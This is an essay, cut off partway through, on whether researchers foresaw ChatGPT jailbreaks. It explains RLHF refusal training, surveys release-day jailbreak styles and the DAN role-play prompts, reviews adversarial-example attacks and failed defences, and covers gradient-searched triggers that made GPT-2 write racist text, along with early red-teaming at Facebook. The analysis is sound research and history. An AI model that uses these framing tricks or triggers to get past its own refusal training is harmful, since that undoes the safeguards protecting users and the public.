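# Who foresaw chatbot jailbreaks and the fragility of refusal training

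## What broke in ChatGPT's refusals, and what would count as foreseeing it?

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, but within a day users had written prompts that got around many of those refusals. An input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse soon became known as a jailbreak. Three research communities had spent years before ChatGPT's release warning about AI in different ways, and each can plausibly claim to have foreseen this. Whether any of them did depends on what exactly failed and what a prediction must include to deserve credit.

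### How a text predictor learns to refuse

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably do what someone asks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, such as one about a young man's adventure in a distant era, which is a reasonable continuation of a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, which the researchers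 had made by training GPT-3 further, wrote a story about the frog.

That further training had three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts (a prompt is the text that a user sends), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Then came ratings. Contractors looked at between four and nine model-written answers to the same prompt and ranked them, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, and training picks its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

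$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers ranked, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred in a given pair, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, $\sigma$ gives 0.88, which we can read as an estimated 88% chance that a contractor would choose it.

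The last step gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On about 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the model towards whatever scores well. The quantity it maximises is

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,E\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

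where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitation-trained model from the first step. Only the reward term asks for something new. The $\beta$ term penalises drift away from the imitation-trained model, and the $\gamma$ term (whose $x$ is ordinary text from the original training data) rewards the model for still predicting such text well. Ouyang and colleagues added the $\gamma$ term because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests. So the procedure changes what the model tends to write while making a deliberate effort to keep what it can do. It was also cheap: the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, which is under 2%.

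None of this yet produces a chatbot that refuses requests. During InstructGPT's training, the contractors put helpfulness first, and Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They added that the same techniques could teach models to refuse, and that they planned to try this. In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) describes using the same method with conversations instead of single prompts. Trainers wrote both sides of a dialogue, then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning on the results. The announcement does not explain how ChatGPT learned to refuse, but one obvious way is for trainers to write polite refusals and for raters to rank such refusals above compliant answers.

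Refusal training of this sort makes one kind of reply more probable after certain kinds of request, rather than giving the program a list of banned subjects to consult. Only testing can show how far the effect extends to requests unlike those in the training data. InstructGPT's training had already carried over to some unfamiliar requests and not to others. The model followed instructions in French, although over 96% of its training data was English. But when the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They suspected that too few of their training prompts had contained a false premise.

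In addition to refusal training, OpenAI used a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content. The research paper *Jailbroken* (2023) treats both as ways to restrict a model to a "safe" subset of its capabilities. This description leaves open what happens to the other capabilities.

### From release day to DAN

The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected the methods users had found by the end of ChatGPT's first day. Most presented the forbidden request as something else. Users asked for the answer as fiction, as a poem, as lines for an actor, or in a cutesy internet dialect. Some announced an invented "mode" in which the usual rules supposedly did not apply. Others asked for examples of bad behaviour, ostensibly so developers could train against them, and one user got ChatGPT to suggest ways of jailbreaking itself. The results included instructions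 for hot-wiring a car.

Not everything worked. A user who claimed to need the facts for the accuracy of a novel got nowhere, and the post's author already saw signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards. Some readers also doubted that the recipes in the screenshots were real; they looked like the film version. (For the question of who foresaw jailbreaks this makes little difference. The refusal failed whether or not the answer behind it was any good.)

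By 5 December the patching was visible. A short request to switch modes had worked the day before, but ChatGPT now replied that it had no other mode. A longer version of the request still worked. Poems, raps and dialogues worked on some tries and not on others. The refusals could also be hard to get around. On 10 December Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national-security site Lawfare, wrote that ChatGPT seemed "remarkably resistant" when he tried to get it to produce antisemitic material. He and his co-authors later succeeded, and published the results to show the "relative ease" of doing so.

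The best-known family of jailbreaks, DAN, appeared in the middle of that month. Users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who was free of all restrictions. Sources disagree about who invented it. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, credits the Reddit user u/Seabout with the first guide, on 15 December 2022. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, credits u/walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who told her that his prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. The news site Slashdot also names walkerspider, and quotes a sample answer in which DAN gives the date as 14 December. That would put him a day ahead of u/Seabout, but it is weak evidence because ChatGPT had no access to a clock.

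New versions followed quickly. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December 2022 and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI cracked down on such prompts. On 4 February another Reddit user posted DAN 5.0, which added threats against the character if it failed to comply. By 6 February people on the same forum were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to react to the name "DAN". OpenAI's content policy at the time prohibited output related to hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception. Vice reported that users had been getting prohibited responses through this role-play since December.

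Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating the chatbot "as a data operation" and that users were helping to build its guardrails by attacking them. If he was right, OpenAI had planned to learn from at least some of the first-day failures. Others thought the company had simply misjudged its own precautions.

### The three groups

Ethics critics are researchers and writers concerned mainly with the present harms of AI, such as bias, toxicity and companies' lack of accountability for the systems they deploy. They include Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020; and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms.

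Existential-risk researchers worry mainly about humans losing control of advanced AI. The best known include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center.

Robustness researchers come from machine learning and computer security. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a trained model fail. Ian Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini and Aleksander Madry became well known partly through this work.

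Some people belong to more than one group. Dan Hendrycks built robustness tests for image classifiers and then co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which focuses on existential risk. Christiano worried about where AI was going, but he also helped develop the training method as a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, which cites Bender on the harms of language models. Raji and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had written a report with three colleagues about paying people to report algorithmic harms, an idea they took from computer security. OpenAI names that report as part of the inspiration for a contest it ran at ChatGPT's launch, which offered up to $500 in credits for useful feedback on the system's faults. Because the groups overlap this much, it makes more sense to grade dated statements than people.

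### What a checkable prediction looks like

In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard at precautions, but had nobody on its team as creative about breaking things as the combined internet. Others replied that he had misread the company, since the attacks were easy to find and OpenAI's own announcement had warned that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. That warning could not settle the argument, because it was about as consistent with a few rare failures as with refusals collapsing on the first day.

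Yudkowsky then proposed that developers avoid such arguments in future by writing down what they expect before a release, in enough detail that the actual outcome matches the prediction and a much milder one would have been a pleasant surprise. They could circulate this inside the company, or say openly that they know of attacks that work, expect users to find some of them at once, and intend to keep the system running anyway.

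He thought a more credible version would use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a text. Anyone who has the text can quickly compute its hash, but nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, and changing a single letter changes the whole hash. A developer who knows of four serious attacks writes a description of each and publishes only the hashes before launch. Attackers learn nothing useful from them. Once users have found the attacks themselves, the developer releases the descriptions, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the descriptions existed before the launch.

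A matching hash shows that the developer knew of an attack, but not how often the developer expected it to work, unless the hashed text includes a number. A company that published a thousand hashed predictions and later revealed the text of only the four that had come true would have shown very little.

The scheme guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was, and to remember one's earlier expectations as closer to it than they were. Yudkowsky guessed that many of OpenAI's staff had already convinced themselves that they had expected everything, and he said he would discount their recollections accordingly. A text with a fixed date is a fairly good defence against this bias, which can distort even sincere memories.

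The same suspicion should apply to everyone who claimed afterwards to have known, including Yudkowsky, and to anyone who searches old papers already knowing what to look for. For example, a 2019 warning that bad actors could misuse language models would not have been a prediction about refusals, even if it looks prophetic next to the screenshots of December 2022. It would have been just as true if ChatGPT's refusals had held and all the misuse had come from models that had no refusals.

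### Five claims and four grades

"Someone will jailbreak it" is too coarse a prediction to grade, because it bundles together several things that a person could believe or doubt separately. There are five of them:

1. **Training hides a capability without removing it.** ChatGPT supplied in verse what it had declined to supply in prose. If training had erased the underlying ability, no rewording would have brought it back. The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, described ChatGPT playing the part of Yudkowsky, explaining in his voice why its own answers were wrong, and then giving them anyway.
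2. **Users will attack on purpose.** A developer might instead expect most faults to surface in ordinary use. OpenAI asked at launch particularly for reports of harmful outputs in "non-adversarial conditions", though also for feedback on novel risks.
3. **Plain language will be enough.** One could believe that determined attackers would get through and still expect them to need programming skills or access to the model's internals. The release-day users had a text box.
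4. **Attacks can be automated and will transfer.** Here a search algorithm finds the jailbreak, and it then works on models other than the one it was found on. Nothing in the first weeks tested this, but in July 2023 Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, passed on success rates for one automated method of 53.6% against OpenAI's GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude-2.
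5. **Patches and larger models will not end the problem for years.** Someone could have accepted all the other claims and still expected a fix by the next version. As late as June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was writing about a plain rewording that had got past a refusal by Claude Fable 5, although he thought it absurd to call that one a jailbreak.

Each group's published record gets one of four grades on each claim. A claim is *stated* if someone in the group made it explicitly in a dated text, *implied* if it follows from a published text by one short inference, *absent* if neither holds, and *denied* if the group expected the opposite. For example, a researcher who wrote in 2021 that people would get round a chatbot's training by asking it to play a part would have stated the claim about plain language. A researcher who showed that ordinary rephrasing switches off a trained behaviour,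 without mentioning attackers, would have implied it. If a researcher wrote only that chatbots can be offensive, the claim would be absent.

To count, a statement has to meet four conditions. First, it has to predate 30 November 2022. This excludes some of the clearest statements, which came a few days too late. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, for example, flatly asserts that users will find a way to whatever capability a system has. It states the first claim as well as one could want, but it doesn't count. Second, the statement has to have been public, since nobody can check a private worry. Third, it has to concern trained language systems or clearly cover them, so a warning about robots or image classifiers qualifies only if its argument plainly applies to language models too. Fourth, it has to rule out some outcome, which the imaginary sentence from 2019 does not do.

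If someone warned in one paper that training would leave capabilities in place, but predicted in another that better training would soon fix the problem, both statements count. Even a careful critic can easily leave out the misses. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* judged Yudkowsky's reliability from a set of his past predictions, and its author later called it "a significant oversight" not to have explained how those examples were chosen. The danger is greatest with people who have published a lot, because twenty years of warnings will contain some sentences that fit almost any failure.

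## What did research on adversarial examples imply for chatbots?

Robustness researchers had been deliberately breaking trained models for nine years when ChatGPT came out, so their papers are a natural place to look for a prediction. Most of the early papers are about image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda". These programs don't hold conversations or refuse requests, so the grades for this group depend on how much of what the researchers learned from pictures carries over to a program that reads and writes text.

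### Small changes to pictures

Every classifier has a loss function, $L(x,y)$, which measures how badly the model does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Training changes the model to make the loss small on a large set of labelled images. An attacker leaves the model alone and changes the image, to make the loss large:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

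Here $\delta$ is the change, one small number for each pixel, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the altered picture close to the original. The altered picture $x+\delta_{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial example if the model gives it the wrong label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a variant of the formula above to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. On every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked for each image they tried. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable,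 but accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. This would explain how a network could do well on ordinary tests and still fail on slightly altered versions of almost every test image.

They also found that an image altered to fool one network sometimes fools another. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves, trained a network on each half, and gave the second network images that they had altered to fool the first. The effect was fairly weak, with the second network getting 5.9% of them wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. But when they scaled the same changes up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. So an attacker with no access to a model could practise on a substitute, though less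 reliably.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a large effect if an attacker chooses their directions. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who raises inputs with positive weights by $\epsilon$ and lowers those with negative weights by $\epsilon$ increases the sum by $\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs, so with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01 (an invented figure), the sum rises by about 10.5. Shifts of the same size with random signs would nearly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.03.

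Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. This suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists how much the loss would rise for a tiny increase in each pixel, and it takes only one pass of calculation to compute. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the method made one network mislabel 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reproduces the method's best-known result, in which an unnoticeable change to an image switches its label from "panda" to "gibbon".

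An obvious remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, generating new examples against the current model throughout training, and the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was still fooled, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. This method, called adversarial training, resembles what Sean McGregor thought OpenAI was doing with its users' jailbreaks.

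### Why defences kept failing

Over the next few years researchers published dozens of other defences. By 2017 some had given up on labelling altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these methods, from seven papers.

One of the ten defences is probably the closest thing in this literature to refusal training. It adds an "adversarial" label and trains the network to give attacks that label. The retrained network caught 98.5% of attacks from an adversary who did not know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly against the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to be only about 10% larger than before.

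An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against adaptive attacks, five of the ten detection methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six of the ten were significantly weaker than their inventors believed even against attacks that ignored them. To simulate an attacker who did not know a detector's parameters, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on different data, then used attacks that fooled the substitute against the original.

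Could a developer stack several imperfect defences? *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on three such combinations, or ensembles, and concludes that they gave little more protection than their individual parts. The same altered images often got past several defences at once. (OpenAI also stacked defences at ChatGPT's launch, with a separate filter on top of refusal training, though two layers that work in different ways might share fewer weaknesses than these image detectors did.)

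Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why many defences had looked stronger than they were. Most strong attacks use the gradient to change an image in small steps that raise the model's loss. If a defence first passes the image through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient, the attack stalls and accuracy stays high, so the defence appears to work even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Because the clean-up step returns nearly the same image it receives, Athalye and colleagues could calculate the gradient as if the step returned the image unchanged. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work.

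Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to hold against an attacker with full access to the model. They left out two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine depended on broken gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, and reduced four of them to 0% accuracy. A version of adversarial training from Aleksander Madry's group held up best on the harder images. It was right 47% of the time on small colour photographs, where an undefended network with no attacker present scored about 95%. Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

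Defences against adversarial examples remained fragile even as researchers tested them more rigorously. The share of defence papers that tried adaptive attacks on their own proposals rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every defence they had initially selected.

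These three papers alone describe thirty broken defences. Carlini worked on all three, and a small group of unusually skilled attackers might be a poor guide to what ordinary users could do. But the inventors had tried to test their own defences, and often could not tell that the defences had failed.

### Words instead of pixels

In 2014 it was not obvious that attacks on images would have a counterpart in text. Text is made of separate units called tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, and any reader can see even one replacement.

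*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed that text models could be fragile too. Jia and Liang used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. A program inserted into each paragraph a sentence designed to distract the model without changing the correct answer or misleading a human reader. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When the program could also add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four models fell to 7%.

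These models only picked answers out of a paragraph. A system that composes its own sentences can also produce text its developers do not want anyone to read, a failure that matters more for chatbots. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018), Tianxing He and James Glass searched for inputs that could make early dialogue systems give unpleasant replies. For a model trained on telephone conversations, these replies included an insult and several ways of saying that the speaker did not want to help. The inputs were everyday words in a rambling order, with many repetitions.

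Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came closest to a modern automated jailbreak. They looked for a short string that would cause the same failure when attached to any input. Their program started with filler such as a repeated "the", used the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired output more likely across a batch of inputs, swapped in the best ones, and repeated the process. Finding the string required full access to the model, but anyone could then copy and paste it.

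On a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, one-word triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. In question answering, a trigger caused one model to answer 72% of "why" questions with a violent phrase the researchers had chosen. They had made that trigger using a different model and then shortened it.

The experiment on GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, bears most directly on ChatGPT. Wallace and colleagues searched for a prefix, or trigger, that would lead the model to write racist text, and found that about thirty sample statements were enough to define that goal. With a six-token trigger, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produced an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. When they prompted it with only the most loaded token in the trigger, it did so in 2 of 100. The same trigger also worked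 on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of the outputs were explicitly racist and the writing was more fluent.

GPT-2 was a base model that nobody had trained to avoid racist text, so the trigger could steer it without overcoming a refusal. The trigger was also gibberish. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the search updated each token separately, which tends to produce nonsensical phrases, and a successor in 2021 tried to fix this by generating the whole phrase together. Wallace and colleagues had suggested grammatical triggers as future work.

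### Attackers without a rulebook

By 2018 some robustness researchers had begun to doubt that small, bounded changes were the right thing to study. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty recent papers that gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowed only tiny alterations to it. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that restriction and found no compelling example. They also pointed out that knocking over a stop sign is much easier than subtly altering it to confuse self-driving cars, a popular motivating example.

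Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by what they can submit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to preserve the content, but can crop or reframe the picture as crudely as viewers will tolerate. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement. A "content troll" wants to get objectionable material onto a social network and will change it in any way that preserves its meaning. The least constrained attacker can submit anything.

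To test attacks outside the usual limits, they drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits. A person could still read the digits, but it took a median of only six tries to find an error in the best defence then available, which had withstood many attacks within those limits. The attack needed no knowledge of the model. They also collected examples from users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People who presumably had no expertise in machine learning had fooled it for fun, in one case with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

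*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Brown, Carlini and colleagues including Ian Goodfellow and Paul Christiano, proposed a contest based on the same idea. Defenders would submit a program that labels pictures as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the program, could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed was one or the other. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

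In the contest, abstaining was the safe response to any suspicious input, much as refusing is for a chatbot. But a program that always abstains is useless, so the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A chatbot developer faces a similar constraint when deciding how readily a model should refuse. Brown and colleagues wrote that all known machine-learning systems made blatant, confident errors when facing an adversary, but they rejected the view that progress was impossible and offered the contest as a way to make some.

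### Average failures and worst failures

The contest separated two quantities that are easy to confuse, how often a model fails on typical inputs and whether an opponent can make it fail at all. If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a chatbot wrongly answers 0.1% of forbidden requests, a tester who tries 100 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and over 5,000 it is more than 99%. To keep the chance below 1% over a million attempts, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

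Real attempts are not independent. If the 0.1% comes from a few odd requests that always succeed, and the rest always fail, someone who repeats one ordinary request 1,000 times will probably fail every time. The formula is more accurate for many users trying different requests.

An attacker who searches for errors does better than the formula predicts, because each attempt can build on the last. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model erred on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary test cases, about the rate the developer above hoped for. They warned that this result might not hold for real images. Goodfellow, a co-author, partly dissented, arguing that security usually depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, rather than on how much of the space of possible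 inputs they fill. By that standard, DAN was a serious failure regardless of ChatGPT's average refusal rate, because thousands of people could paste a prompt that one user had written.

### From classifiers to refusals

Someone who had read these papers by November 2022 could have built an argument about ChatGPT from five premises:

1. A refusal is something a network has learned to output for certain inputs, as a classifier has learned to output a label.
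2. Networks that do well on ordinary inputs still fail on some others, and a deliberate search finds these much faster than random testing does.
3. A chatbot's users can type whatever they like and try again after each refusal.
4. Some of them will want what the chatbot refuses to provide.
5. Developers have no defence that reliably holds once attackers have adapted to it.

It follows that some users will get past the refusals, and that patches will probably not stop them for long. The first premise comes from how OpenAI trained the model, the third from the fact that ChatGPT was a public website with a text box, and the fourth from Gilmer and colleagues. The rest come from the experiments on pictures and text. However, the evidence for the last premise comes almost entirely from pictures, and even there adversarial training had given real but partial protection.

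Unlike pictures, text is discrete. This could have been a serious obstacle to extending the argument to chatbots, but Wallace and colleagues had largely dealt with it by 2019. The research was restricted to tiny changes, but this does not protect chatbots, because an attacker who can submit anything can also submit a tiny change. The restriction did make the research less informative, because thousands of hours spent on invisible changes to pixels revealed little about which larger changes people would find easiest. Gilmer and colleagues also observed that the best solutions to the small-change problem did not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

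A more substantial problem is that most of the attacks above used the model's parameters, which ChatGPT's users did not have. Attackers could instead develop an attack on one model and transfer it to another, but evidence from 2019 suggested that this worked inconsistently. When Wallace and colleagues tried their question-answering triggers on models with different designs, success rates ranged from about 4% to 50%. A cautious reader could have concluded that only specialists with access to a similar model would be able to attack ChatGPT.

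The release-day users did not need gradients. They asked for a poem or a scene from a play. These papers do not describe attackers who tell the model a story, give it a part to act or argue with it. The omission is understandable, because image classifiers do not take instructions and GPT-2 did not reliably follow them. Training models to do what people ask gave attackers a new method. The research on text pointed most directly to attacks that use machine-generated gibberish, and those were first used on refusal-trained chatbots in 2023, months after the poems.

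Gilmer and colleagues came closest to foreseeing role-play jailbreaks. They wrote that if an attacker has an easier route to the goal than causing a labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security. For example, an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of altering it so that a car's vision system mislabels it. Both points suggest that attackers would use whatever method was easiest, though neither is a prediction of role-play.

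### A forecast of slow progress

A forecasting contest more directly tested expectations of how quickly the problem would go away. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best published results on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Three benchmarks measured capabilities, and the fourth measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The first-year results were as follows.

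| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only area where progress fell short of the forecast. It fell slightly short, within the range the forecasters had considered plausible, while the mathematics and knowledge results were both outside their 90% intervals. Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties improved slowly. One year of results, with only one robustness benchmark, is too little evidence to establish that.

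The level of robustness is more informative than the miss. Nearly nine years after Szegedy and colleagues described the problem, the best defence still failed on a third of small pictures, even though there were only ten possible answers and attackers could make only small changes. Madry's method had classified 47% correctly under attack when Athalye and colleagues tested it in early 2018. A linear extrapolation from these two results reaches 95%, the accuracy of an undefended network with no attacker, around the end of 2028, though this is a crude estimate and the tests may have differed in detail. Anyone who expected chatbots to resist unrestricted attacks by their next version would have needed a reason to think that refusals were much easier to defend than image classifiers.

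### Grades for the robustness researchers

The claim that users will attack on purpose is graded *stated*. Wallace and colleagues warned that triggers could spread widely and let anyone attack a language model, and Gilmer and colleagues treated trolls and spammers as a normal part of deployment. On either account, developers could not expect faults to surface mainly through innocent use.

The claim about automation and transfer is also rated *stated*, again because Wallace and colleagues demonstrated both on a language model. Tramèr and colleagues did write that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they meant that no single ready-made attack would break every defence, and that a person had to tailor the search to each one. Their own attacks were still computer searches. Their statement therefore limits the claim without contradicting it, though the claim would have misled anyone who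 took it to mean that one program would work unchanged on every future chatbot.

*Implied* is about the highest grade the record supports for the claim that plain language will be enough. Jia and Liang had shown that an added sentence could make a text model fail without misleading people, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote that attackers who controlled the whole input could find errors easily, even with no expertise. Combining these two points takes only a short inference. But this is a weak case of the grade, because programs chose the sentences in Jia and Liang's experiment and neither work covers persuasion.

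These papers imply more strongly that patches and larger models will not end the problem for years. This is the natural inference from the run of broken defences between 2017 and 2020, and the GPT-2 trigger had lost little of its effect on a model three times the size. But none of the papers gives a date. Goodfellow and colleagues thought in 2014 that better training methods might eventually escape the trade-off between models that are easy to train and models that resist attack, and Brown and colleagues hoped a contest would bring a solution closer. Both groups were optimistic about the long run, but neither promised a quick fix.

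The remaining claim, that training hides a capability without removing it, is graded *absent*. An adversarial example shows that a model can give a wrong answer, but not that a model trained to withhold a right answer can still produce it. The detector with the extra label comes close to showing this, because the network still produced its old labels once an attacker got past the new one, but nobody had tried to remove its ability to recognise digits. These papers gave good reason to expect ChatGPT's refusals to fail, but no way to know whether the output would then be a usable answer or nonsense.

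## Who had already broken safety-trained language models before ChatGPT?

Between 2019 and 2022, teams at Facebook, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Anthropic looked for faults in their own language models by hiring contractors to make them misbehave, then trained the models against the faults they found. This practice is called red teaming. The contractors mostly typed ordinary sentences into a text box, as ChatGPT's users later did, whereas most of the earlier attacks on image models had relied on a program that could read the model's parameters.

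### A filter that learned from its attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook began with a filter, which they trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to label messages as safe or offensive (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019). They expected people to attack any such filter, and pointed to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had shut down after users attacked it.

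They then asked paid online crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the filter marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries for each point. After collecting 1,000 of these messages, Dinan and colleagues retrained the filter on them and had the workers attack it again.

Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original filter, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. They also moved on to negation, figures of speech and insults that only make sense to someone who knows a little about the world. When the researchers asked for offensive messages with no filter to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained a common obscenity and 2.8% contained the word "not". In the third round of attacks, 1.2% contained a common obscenity and 9.8% contained "not".

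In a fourth round the workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a single message, and their average rose to 2.89. The filter checked each message without its context, so workers could write replies that were offensive only in context. In one conversation a speaker mentioned loving to read, and the worker replied that reading the menu didn't count.

Dinan and colleagues concluded that a filter has to train on real attacks to withstand them. On the single-message attacks, a filter trained this way had an F1 score of 67.6, against 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a filter catches with the share of the messages it flags that are in fact offensive. But when the kind of attack changed, the workers regained a little under half of the success they had lost over three rounds.

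### Chatbots that learned to change the subject

The next year an overlapping team at Facebook turned to chatbots. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers hold 5,784 conversations, each 14 turns long, with several chatbots and try to provoke unsafe replies. Workers got better at this with practice, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. They also did better when the researchers advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing.

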